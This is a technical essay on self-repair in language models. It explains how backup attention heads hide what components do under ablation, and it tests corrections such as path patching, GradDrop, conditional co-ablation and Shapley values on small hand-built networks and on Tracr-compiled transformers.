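# Testing corrections for self-repair on models with planted backup circuits

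## Self-repair and why its corrections need a known answer

Self-repair happens when later parts of a language model respond to the removal of a component and partly restore the model's output. This complicates mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which parts of a trained network produce a given behaviour. The field's basic experiment is to remove a part and measure how much worse the output gets. If another part compensates, the removed part looks less important than it was, and the compensating part looks idle in the intact model. Several methods are meant to correct for this. They are difficult to check on an ordinary trained model because nobody knows for certain what its parts do, so some researchers have tested them on networks in which they planted the backup components themselves.

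### Components, effects and ablations

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP layer works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into logits, one score for every token that could come next. Here, a component is any part of the model that can be removed on its own, usually a head or an MLP layer.

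Because components add their outputs together, we can measure a component's effect on the logit of the right answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the component's own output contributes to that logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the component is removed and all later layers recompute. Self-repair is a gap between the direct and total effects.

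Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) lists four substitutes. Zero ablation uses zeros, which is simple, but that value never occurs in training for most networks. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, which removes only what varies between inputs. Noise ablation uses the component's output on the same input with random noise added. Resample ablation uses its output on a different real input and averages the effect over several such inputs. McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation the most principled because every substitute is a value that the network produces naturally.

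The choice of ablation method affects how much self-repair one sees. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows a head that pushed towards the right token, yet zero-ablating it could raise that token's logit.

### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

The best-known case of self-repair comes from indirect object identification, a small grammatical task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. They measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

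Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. It replaces a head's output with its output on a different sentence, here one with three unrelated names, and lets the change travel only along a chosen route, such as straight to the logits. The other heads keep their original values. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number) stood out for their direct contribution to the right name. They attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so Wang and colleagues named them name movers. In a general test of copying, all three had the name among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

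To see whether they had missed any heads of the same kind, Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once by mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, the main contributors were now heads that had contributed little before. They named eight of these heads backup name movers.

In the terms used from here on, the name movers are primaries, which perform the task in the intact model, and the backup name movers are dormant backups, which contribute little until the primaries are removed. The real heads fit these terms only loosely. Only four of the eight backups behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it. Wang and colleagues classed as backups the heads that belonged to no other group and had an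 effect above 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Two other heads also contributed to the repair. They normally push against the right name, but after the removal both pushed less, and one began to support it. Rushing and Nanda add that on more general text the backups sometimes move names with nothing removed, so their dormancy is specific to this task.

Wang and colleagues imagine a simpler form of redundancy, in which a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either alone is enough to give the answer. Because both copies are always active, neither has to react when the other is ablated. Ablating only one therefore has no visible effect, and an analyst who finds one copy can reproduce the behaviour perfectly and never look for the other.

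### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused the backups. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it might well encourage spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They named this self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when some are cut off.

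They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they first recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred next token. Then they ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at the last token, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and recorded the direct effects again. The compensation is the sum of the changes in all later layers' direct effects. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect it to do at least as much, since it can also disrupt later layers.

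In the worked examples, one later attention layer contributed more, while the others hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. At layer 23 of 32, where the fit was closest, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes, and almost all of that compensation came from the MLP layers. The 92% is therefore good evidence that the network responds in a regular way, but poor evidence for dormant backups, because suppressing a token less when there is less to suppress is a different mechanism from activating a backup component.

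Ablating a whole layer is a large intervention, and the prompts were of one narrow kind, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers show self-repair on average, but the amount varies enormously from token to token and sometimes exceeds the head's original direct effect.

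### Three families of correction

The corrections are meant to undo different parts of the damage. Path-specific effects are meant to restore the primary component's score. To measure them, one changes a component's output but lets the change travel only along certain routes, holding the others at their intact values. Later components then cannot react, so the primary should regain the score that repair had hidden. Path patching is one such method. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another, GradDrop, which estimates effects from gradients and repeats the estimate with one layer blocked at a time, so that a direct effect and an opposite indirect one cannot cancel in every pass.

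Joint and conditional ablation are meant to detect the redundancy itself. Joint ablation removes several components together and compares the damage with the sum of the damages from removing each alone. If the joint damage is larger, the components had been compensating for one another. Conditional ablation starts from a set of known primary components, which the analyst must supply. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each remaining component's ablation effect with the primaries present and with them removed, then ranks components by how much the effect grows. A dormant backup should rank near the top. However, the method does not produce corrected scores for the primaries.

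Shapley values, from game theory, are supposed to deal with both sides at once. A component's Shapley value is the average effect it adds over all possible orders of restoring the components to an empty network. If a primary and its backup can each do the whole job alone, each comes before the other in half of the orders, so they get equal credit.

### What a trained model cannot settle

Suppose that a head has a direct effect of 1, but ablating it reduces the output by only 0.3. A path-specific correction raises its score from 0.3 to 1. This is right if a dormant backup supplied the missing 0.7 after the ablation, because the head contributed the full 1 in the intact model. But Rushing and Nanda describe another arrangement that gives the same two numbers, in which the head adds 1, a later component always removes 0.7 of it, and ablating the head eliminates both effects. In that case, the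 head's net contribution to the intact model is only 0.3, and the corrected score wrongly includes the 0.7 that the later component cancels.

With only two components, we can tell the cases apart by looking at the later one in the intact model. In a trained model, thousands of neurons shift a little after every ablation, some up and some down, and nobody has a list of their proper roles to compare with. Rushing and Nanda concede that it is unclear what the "true effect" of a fully repaired head is.

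Self-repair matters less for finding primaries when the repair is partial. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit analysis only has to decide whether a component belongs to the circuit, and that a few components are usually far more important than the rest. A primary that loses half its score to repair will therefore still be identified. But they accept that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, where a primary could be missed. Backups can be missed in either case, because a backup's score in the intact model may be close to zero.

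The reference labels for backups pose a further problem because they come from a method much like those under test. The eight heads in GPT-2 small were labelled backups because they had a large direct effect once the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and report that a ranking imitating the original measurement recovers the eight slightly better than their own method does. They also run causal checks that do not use the labels. Still, in any score against those labels, a head with an effect of 1.9% counts as a false alarm and one with 2.1% as a hit.

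A correction can also introduce errors. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary ablation scores mix a component's path-specific effect with its interactions with the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, removing the interactions pushes the scores of some heads almost to zero, including heads that detect the repeated name, because they contribute only while other heads are active. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could recognise this as an error because earlier researchers had put a great deal of effort into explaining that one circuit, but no such explanation exists for most behaviours of most models.

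A planted circuit is a mechanism that someone deliberately builds into a network, so the right answer is known before any method is run. The builder can set the weights by hand, train the network until it contains the intended circuit, or compile the weights from a program. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler for this purpose in *Tracr*, and argue that it is usually unclear whether an interpretation has succeeded when the model learned its own program. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, also see the lack of a known map from weights to roles as an obstacle to evaluating methods, and they assembled 121 compiled programs for which the map is known. To test corrections for self-repair, the builder must plant a primary component, a backup and some components that do nothing. Without the components that do nothing, a method that raises every score would appear to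 work, because it would also raise the right ones.

With such a network, we can test separately whether a correction restores the primary's importance and whether it finds the backup. A path-specific score may restore the primary's full value but still leave a perfectly dormant backup at zero, because a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model has no effect along any path. Conditional growth may find the backup but leave the primary's score unchanged.

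Even with a planted backup, the tester has to choose what "importance" means before scoring a method. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the layers that compensate once it is ablated, and full knowledge of the wiring would not answer that. Planted circuits may also be unrealistic. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that findings on synthetic transformers may not carry over to trained ones, and Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum bar. Failing on a planted backup therefore counts heavily against a method, but passing only means that the method has not been ruled out.

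### Scoring a search for backups

Methods that look for backup heads usually rank the candidates, so we need a number that measures how good the ranking is. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Excluding the three name movers leaves 141 candidates, 8 of which are backups.

ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. It equals the share of the 8 × 133 = 1,064 such pairs that are in the right order, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does scoring every candidate zero. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. For each backup, one computes the fraction of backups among all heads from the top of the ranking down to that backup, then averages the eight fractions. A random order gives about 0.09 on average. Precision at 8 is the share of backups among the first eight heads.

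The measures can disagree badly, as two invented rankings show:

| Places of the eight backups | ROC-AUC | Average precision | Precision at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 18 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 and 25 to 28 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

Both rankings put 80 of the 1,064 pairs in the wrong order, so they have the same AUC. Yet the first eight heads include no backups in the first ranking and four in the second. A ranking can thus have an AUC above 0.9 even if its top entries are useless for finding backups, because there are so many other heads to rank below the backups.

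With only eight backups, a ranking can also score well by chance. Gong and colleagues shuffled the backup labels 10,000 times and scored their ranking against each shuffle. The mean AUC was 0.50, as expected, but one shuffle in twenty reached about 0.67 or more, so an AUC of around 0.65 on this circuit is hard to distinguish from chance. The AUC is even coarser in small planted networks. With one backup and four other candidates, there are only four pairs to compare, so the AUC moves in steps of 0.25 (0.125 with ties), and it is better to look at the scores themselves.

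## Three small networks worked by hand

Let p be a primary component, b a second component that may or may not back it up, and n an inert unit that never affects the output y. Each has an activation of 1 in the intact network and 0 after ablation. Three formulas for y give three networks to test:

- Network A has a dormant backup: y = p + (1 − p)b.
- Network B has always-on duplicates: y = min(1, p + b).
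- Network C takes an average: y = (p + b)/2.

In network A, b writes (1 − p)b into the output, which is 0 while p is present and 1 once p is removed. In network B, both components always write 1, but the output is capped at 1, so removing either one doesn't change it. In network C, each component supplies half of the output and neither can replace the other.

Philosophers of causation have long studied the difference between A and B, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies their vocabulary to neural networks. In overdetermination, an effect has several causes that are each sufficient on their own, as in B. In preemption, one cause forestalls another that would have produced the same effect, as in A, the backup heads of GPT-2 and the Hydra effect. An ablation is a version of the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without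 it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a case where this test fails, in which Jane and Julie both poison Bob and he dies. If either dose was enough to kill him, he would have died without the other, so the test counts neither as a cause.

### The scores and their formulas

D(M) is the fall in the output when we remove a set of components M. The single-ablation score of p is D(p) = y(intact) − y(p removed). In network A, b takes over when we remove p, and p keeps working when we remove b, so both components score 0. In B, the remaining duplicate keeps the output at its cap, so both components again score 0. In C, each removal lowers the output by ½.

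A gradient score can be computed without removing a component. It multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to the component's activation by the change an ablation would make to that activation, which here has size 1. In A, the derivative is 1 − b for p and 1 − p for b, and both are 0 in the intact network. In B, both derivatives are also 0, because p + b is 2, which is far enough above the cap that a small change in either component does not change the output. In C, both derivatives are ½.

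To measure a path-specific effect, we remove p but hold b's output at its value in the intact network. Wang and colleagues do the same in a real model with path patching. They freeze every other head, record what the changed head sends to a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream, and pass only that on to the logits.

In network A, b writes 0 while the network is intact. If we hold b at 0 and remove p, the output falls to 0, so we measure p's full effect of 1. In network B, b writes 1 with or without p, so holding it there changes nothing and p's effect remains 0. The path-specific score of b is 0 in both networks, because b is dormant in A and p still keeps the output at the cap in B.

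The excess of the joint ablation effect over the single effects is D(p, b) − D(p) − D(b). Ablating both p and b brings the output to 0 in all three networks, so D(p, b) is 1. The excess is therefore 1 in A and B, where the single effects are 0, and 0 in C, where they add up to 1.

Conditional growth is the size of D(b | p) minus the size of D(b), where D(b | p) = D(p, b) − D(p) is b's effect once p is gone. Because the output is a single number, we can use the square of an effect as its size. Growth is then 1² − 0² = 1 in A and B, and (½)² − (½)² = 0 in C.

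A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so Gong and colleagues need a single measure of the size of many logit changes. They derive it from the Fisher metric, which describes how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes. The measure is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over inputs. The variance ignores any shift that is the same for every token, as it should, because such a shift doesn't change the model's probabilities. It also gives little weight to changes in tokens that had very low probability in the intact model. Both measurements use the intact model's probabilities, so any growth cannot come from a change in the weights.

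The Shapley value needs the output v(T) of a network in which only the components in T are present. With m components, the value of component i is the sum, over every set T that leaves out i, of

|T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! × [v(T with i) − v(T)].

The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the members of T come before i. Each of our networks has three components, which can be ordered in six ways. In A and B, p adds 1 in the three orders where it comes before b and nothing in the other three, so its value is ½. By symmetry, b's value is also ½. In C, p and b each add ½ in every order, so their values are again ½.

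| Score | A: dormant backup | B: always-on duplicates | C: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation of p, b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Gradient score of p, b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Path-specific effect of p, b | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Joint ablation of p and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excess over the single effects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Growth of b once p is gone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of p, b | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

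The inert unit n scores 0 on every individual measure, and adding it to a joint ablation changes nothing.

### Same removals, same scores

Network C needs no correction. Single ablation already gives each component its half, and none of the corrections disturbs that.

The Shapley values are the same in all three networks, so a value of ½ could come from a dormant backup, an always-on duplicate, or an equal division of labour. It could also come from y = pb, where neither component can do anything alone. Shapley values raise p and b above zero in A and B, but they cannot show whether there was any redundancy to correct for. The joint ablation can, because its excess is 1 in A and B, 0 in C, and −1 for y = pb.

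However, joint ablation cannot distinguish A from B. Both networks output 0 if we remove both p and b, and 1 otherwise. Their outputs match for every set of removed components, so any score computed only from those outputs must match too. This includes single ablation, joint ablation, conditional growth and Shapley values. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that people can prune trained networks without much loss of performance, which is good evidence that redundancy is common. But pruning is also a removal experiment, so it cannot show which kind is common.

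Path-specific effects can distinguish the two because measuring them puts the network in a state where p is gone but b writes what it would have written with p present. No removal produces this state. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the general point that two wirings can look identical under whole-component patching but differ under path patching.

We can never find b by measuring path-specific effects on the output, though. To find b in network A, we would have to make b the receiver and check whether removing p changes what b writes. This works because b goes from 0 to 1, but it is also a conditional measurement, since it compares b with p present and with p removed. In network B, the same check shows no change because b writes 1 in both cases.

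Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour can treat networks A and B the same, because they only need to know which components to remove together. Someone who wants to explain how the intact network reaches its answer should credit p alone in A and both components in B. For that explanation, the Shapley value of ½ for b in network A is wrong, since b contributed nothing.

The growth scores also depend on which component the analyst assumes is the primary. If we call b the primary and remove it, p's effect grows from 0 to 1 in both A and B. In network A, we would then mistake p, the real primary, for a backup to b, when b is actually the backup to p.

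### Where to freeze and what to measure

The path-specific result for network A depends on which component computes the factor (1 − p). So far it has been b, whose output changes with p. Suppose instead that b always writes 1 and a later component passes it on only when p is missing. The formula for y and every removal score stay the same. But holding b at its intact value of 1 no longer blocks the repair, because the later component still passes on b's output when p is removed, and p's effect is 0 again. To get the effect of 1, we would have to hold the later component as well. A transformer could easily have this arrangement, with an attention head that always writes a name and an MLP layer that passes the name on only if no other head has supplied it. Freezing only the attention heads would then not block the repair.

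Freezing everything between p and the output blocks the repair, but it leaves only p's direct effect, so it also removes any effect p was supposed to have through other components. Kramár and colleagues note that the direct effect cannot locate a component that contributes to a circuit without writing to the output itself, and that it is zero by definition at every token position except the last. Freezing too little lets the repair through, so we have to choose which components to freeze. In a hand-made network, we can make that choice from the wiring.

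For always-on duplicates, the choice of output measure matters just as much. The softmax in a real transformer, which turns logits into probabilities, flattens out in a similar way to min(1, p + b). Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and p and b each add 10 to the correct token's lead in logits. The lead is 20 with both components, 10 with one and 0 with neither, which gives the correct token a probability of almost exactly 1, 0.99995 and 0.5 respectively. Removing either component alone has a negligible effect on the probability, but removing both lowers it by 0.5, the same pattern as in network B. In logits, removing one component lowers the lead by 10 and removing both lowers it by 20, so the excess is 0, as in network C.

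Switching to logits doesn't change the result for a dormant backup. If b adds its 10 only when p is missing, the lead is 10 with or without p, so ablating p alone still gives an effect of 0. When two components look redundant in probability, the measurement is therefore worth repeating in logits before applying any correction. If the redundancy disappears, the final softmax was causing it. If it remains, the pair could still be always-on duplicates, because a component inside the network can also saturate.

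### Three interchangeable copies

Methods that handle two copies can fail with three. Let y = max(c1, c2, c3), so that any one copy is enough. Every single and pair ablation then has an effect of 0, because a copy always remains, and the output falls only when all three are removed.

An analyst who tests every pair would conclude that these components do nothing. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so allowing for one more copy by testing every triple instead of every pair would take about 47 times as long.

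Conditional growth fails in the same way if the analyst knows only one of the copies. After c1 is removed, removing either c2 or c3 has no effect because the other remains, so both have a growth score of 0, the same as an inert unit. If the analyst removes c1 and c2 first, c3's score rises to 1. The method therefore depends on the analyst supplying enough of the primaries that removing the remaining backup has an effect.

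Shapley values give each copy ⅓ without needing a starting set, because each copy comes first in a third of the orders. This is their clearest advantage over the other corrections. However, an exact calculation needs the output for all 2^m sets of m components, so researchers have to sample orders for real models. Each copy's credit also shrinks as the number of copies grows. With ten copies, each gets 0.1, which may fall below an analyst's cutoff even though the ten together are indispensable.

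We can build a dormant version that gives the same outputs after every removal. We put c1, c2 and c3 in successive layers, and have c2 and c3 each write only the amount still missing when its layer runs. In the intact network, c1 writes 1 and the others write 0. c2 writes 1 if we remove c1, and c3 writes 1 if we remove both c1 and c2.

Holding both c2 and c3 at 0 restores c1's path-specific effect to 1, but holding only c2 at 0 does not, because c3 then supplies the missing answer. A path-specific correction therefore has to block all the backups at once, which is a problem for the gradient version of the correction.

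### GradDrop, the gradient version

Path patching takes separate runs for each component, which becomes impractical when the components are single neurons at single token positions. A 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion of these on a 1,024-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore start from attribution patching (AtP), which estimates all the single-ablation effects at once. AtP runs the model on the original prompt and on a comparison prompt, and records the difference in each activation. A backward pass on the original prompt then gives the gradient for every component, and multiplying the difference by the gradient gives the estimated effect.

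The gradient adds up every route from a component to the output, and routes with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose that a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.95, which makes a true total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just 5%, the estimate drops to 0.0025, which is twenty times too small. GradDrop is meant to prevent such misses. For a model with L layers, it works as follows:

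1. Choose one layer and set to zero all the gradient that flows back through what this layer adds to the residual stream. This has the same result as holding the layer's output at its intact value.
2. Multiply the remaining gradient by the difference in activation, which gives a new estimate for every component.
3. Repeat for each of the L layers.
4. For each component, add up the absolute values of the L estimates and divide by L − 1.

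The divisor is L − 1 because one of the passes blocks the component's own layer and removes its direct effect too. Taking absolute values before adding prevents the estimates from cancelling one another.

Step 1 is the path-specific correction in gradient form. Kramár and colleagues write the full gradient as a sum over paths, each defined by the later layers it passes through. Blocking a layer removes every path through it. In network A, p is in layer 1 and b is in layer 2. The direct path from p contributes +1 to the gradient, and the path through b contributes −1 because b writes less as p grows, so the ordinary gradient is 0. Blocking layer 2 removes the path through b and leaves a gradient of +1.

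But this is only one pass out of many. In a 12-layer network, blocking layer 1 gives 0, and so does blocking any of the ten idle layers, because both paths stay open. The final score is 1/11, or about 0.09, whereas a component with the same direct effect and no backup would score 1. GradDrop therefore raises p above the inert unit but leaves it far below its path-specific effect, and the improvement shrinks as the network gets deeper. It leaves b at 0 because no pass removes p. In network B, both p and b stay at 0 because the output is flat and there are no opposing paths to separate.

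With two dormant backups in succession, GradDrop does not help at all. In the chain from c1 to c3, c1 has a direct path worth +1, a path through c2 worth −1, a path through c3 worth −1, and a path through c2 and then c3 worth +1, which sum to 0. Blocking the layer of c2 or c3 leaves the direct path and the path through the other backup, which cancel. Every pass gives 0, so c1 gets the same score as an inert unit even though it produces the whole output of the intact network. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that GradDrop could fail to break a cancellation like this, but consider it unlikely. Whether it is unlikely in practice depends on how often later components make up for the failure of earlier backups, which can happen with as few as three components.

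GradDrop was not designed for self-repair. Its target is the true effect of ablating a single component. In network A that effect is 0 for p, so by that standard the ordinary gradient is exactly right and GradDrop's 0.09 is an error. The GradDrop paper also recommends checking the highest-ranked components by ablating them one at a time. Ablating p alone in network A has no effect, so this check would reject the component that GradDrop had recovered. The paper suggests that GradDrop probably reduces the distortion from self-repair "to some degree", which fits the small gain in network A.

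Kramár and colleagues' own evidence concerns cancellation in general. On a prompt about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter language model, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that the ordinary estimate had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths. When they averaged over many prompts, GradDrop helped less, because the cancellations differed from prompt to prompt.

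### Why the intact model can hide a backup completely

No score in the table detects b in network A without removing p at some point. Gong and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for a large class of scores. They call a score intact-state if it depends only on what we can record about one component in the unablated model: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating it alone. Gradient scores and single ablations are both intact-state.

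The proof needs only one example, and the example is network A with logits as its output. Choose a pattern of logit changes w that is not the same for every token. Let q be 1 while the primaries are present and 0 once they are gone, and let the model's logits be

base + [q + (1 − q)b] w,

with b and the inert unit n both at 1. Now compare the records of b and n in the intact model. Both have an activation of 1. The derivative is (1 − q)w for b, which is 0 because q is 1, and it is 0 for n because n does not appear in the formula. Ablating either one alone changes nothing. The two records are identical, so any score that we calculate from them must be identical as well.

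After we remove the primaries, q is 0 and b supplies all of w, so the logits don't change. Ablating b then removes w from the logits, while ablating n doesn't change them, so the growth score is the size of w for b and 0 for n. The size of w is positive because w differs between tokens and the softmax gives every token some probability.

This example puts the factor (1 − q) in the formula for the logits, but the result also holds if b itself reacts to the primaries and so writes 0 in the intact model. The inert unit is then a component that could write in the same direction but always writes 0, and its record again matches b's. Both have an output of 0 and a single-ablation effect of 0, and their derivatives are equal because the logits would respond equally to anything either of them wrote.

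The result has three limits. It covers only perfectly dormant backups, and real backups usually do something in the intact model. The example uses a single input, whereas a component that is silent on one task may be active on other text, as the name-moving backups of GPT-2 are. The result also covers only information about one component at a time. In network A, the derivative with respect to p falls from 1 to 0 as b goes from 0 to 1, so the mixed second derivative is −1 for p and b, and it is 0 for p and n. We could measure this without removing anything, and it would distinguish the backup from the inert unit. It would not work for network B, where the output is flat around the intact state and all such derivatives are 0. So the proof shows that no quickly computed list of scores, one per component, can detect every dormant backup, but it leaves open the option of searching for pairs in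 the intact model.

### Conditional growth as a sum of interactions

The three copies showed that redundancy may involve more than two components. Gong and colleagues also work out exactly which joint effects conditional growth captures. The interaction of two components is the excess from the table, I(p, b) = D(p, b) − D(p) − D(b). For three components, it is whatever damage the single effects and the pairs do not account for:

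I(p, b, c) = D(p, b, c) − D(p, b) − D(p, c) − D(b, c) + D(p) + D(b) + D(c).

The interactions of larger sets follow the same pattern of alternating signs. If we count D(p) as the interaction of p alone, the damage from removing any set is the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, including the set itself. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same kind of decomposition for activation patching.

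Take a set S of primaries and a candidate u. The effect of u after S is removed is D(S and u) − D(S). If we write both terms as sums of interactions, every interaction without u appears in both and cancels. This leaves D(u) plus the interactions of u with each single primary, each pair of primaries, and so on up to the whole of S. Removing S therefore changes u's effect by exactly the sum of these interactions, even if the network is nonlinear.

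With three primaries, this sum has seven terms: three that link u to one primary, three that link it to two, and one that links it to all three. Conditioning measures the total without measuring each term separately. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, this takes Gong and colleagues 283 evaluations besides the one on the intact model. Measuring only the interactions with single primaries would take 567 and leave out the other four terms. In GPT-2, leaving them out lowers the AUC for ranking the documented backups by only 0.014. With three interchangeable copies, the shortened sum would miss all of c3's growth when c1 and c2 are gone, because that growth comes entirely from the interaction of all three and the interactions between pairs are 0.

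Interaction terms can also cancel when they are summed. For example, a backup might copy its answer from whichever of two primaries survives. It has no effect while both are present, an effect of 1 when exactly one is missing, and no effect when both are missing, because there is nothing left to copy. Its interaction with each primary is 1 and its interaction with the pair is −2, so the total is 0. Removing both primaries at once therefore makes this backup look inert. Removing just one would reveal it, but removing one was too little for the three interchangeable copies, so an analyst who does not know the wiring should try several subsets of the primaries. This uses up some of the savings from conditioning.

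Growth also compares only the sizes of two effects, not their directions. If d is a component's effect in the intact model and c is the change in that effect when the primaries are removed, growth for a single output number is (d + c)² − d² = 2dc + c². For a perfectly dormant backup, d is 0 and growth is c². But a component whose effect goes from −1 to +1 has a growth of 0, although it now supports the answer it used to oppose. Head 11.2 of GPT-2 small, one of the eight documented backups, reverses in a similar way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured its effect on the logit difference as −0.36 in the intact model and +0.24 after the name movers were removed. Its growth on that measure alone is negative, which would rank it below a component that does nothing.

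## Transformers compiled from programs

Networks A, B and C are formulas, with no tokens, layers or attention heads. A compiled transformer has all of these, and we still know what each part does because its weights come from a program. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, which compiles programs written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute.

### A short program in RASP

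A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Two variables are built in: `tokens` holds the tokens and `indices` holds the position numbers. A program makes new variables from these using two kinds of operation. An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, using only the values at that position, much as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. The select step marks which positions each position reads from, and the aggregate step averages a variable over the marked positions.

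Lindner and colleagues' main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over the marked positions.

On the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the last gives 1, ½, ⅓, ½.

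### From the program to the weights

Tracr first converts the program into a graph that runs from `tokens` and `indices` to the output. It then lists every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed in advance. It needs this list because it gives a categorical variable one direction in the residual stream for each possible value. The direction for the current value holds a 1 and the others hold 0. A numerical variable gets a single direction, which stores its value as a number. In the example, `tokens` and `indices` are categorical, while `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical.

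Next, the compiler translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which work as lookup tables when their inputs and outputs are categorical. Select-aggregate operations become attention heads, which use a softmax to approximate a hard choice. The head gives each marked position a score of 1, each unmarked position 0, and a special token at the start of the sequence ½. It multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, so the marked positions share almost all the attention equally. If no positions are marked, the start token gets almost all the attention. At the third token of x, a, c, x, the first three positions each receive a third of the attention, and the average of their values, 1, 0 and 0, is ⅓.

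The compiler then assigns the operations to layers. `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x`, so its head must come after the MLP that computes `is_x`. Because Tracr's models always start with an attention layer and end with an MLP layer, this program needs four layers, and the first and last do nothing. The compiler also gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, which nothing else writes to at any layer. The resulting model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. It reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

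In this layout, only the component that computes the final variable writes in the output direction. A path-specific correction that freezes everything later would therefore give every other component a score of 0, even the MLP that computes `is_x`, which the program needs.

### Recovering the compiled circuits

The best-known tests on compiled models, from 2023 and 2024, check whether an automatic method can recover the whole circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, ACDC. It treats the model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later component that could read its output. Working backwards from the output, ACDC takes one edge at a time and replaces the value it carries with the value it would carry on a corrupted input, one that doesn't call for the behaviour being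 studied. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. The remaining edges are its proposed circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried this on the x-proportion program above and on a program that reverses a sequence. With corrupted inputs, ACDC did poorly on both, though it did better on the reversal program than the two older methods in the comparison. When they replaced activations with zeros instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

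The gap may come from how the reversal program works. In Lindner and colleagues' version, the program computes `length - indices - 1` for each position, which gives the position to copy from, and a head then fetches the token there. In a three-token input, the first position always copies from the third, whatever the tokens are. If the corrupted input has the same length as the original, everything that computes this number has the same value on both inputs. Swapping one value for the other therefore changes nothing, and ACDC deletes edges that the program needs. Replacing the values with zeros does remove the information. The comparison of positions in the x-proportion program also stays the same when the tokens change.

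The perfect scores with zeros are also partly due to the compiler. An unnecessary edge in a compiled model carries nothing that the receiving component uses, so deleting it changes the output by exactly 0, and even a tiny threshold separates it from the necessary edges. Edges in trained models can rarely be separated this cleanly.

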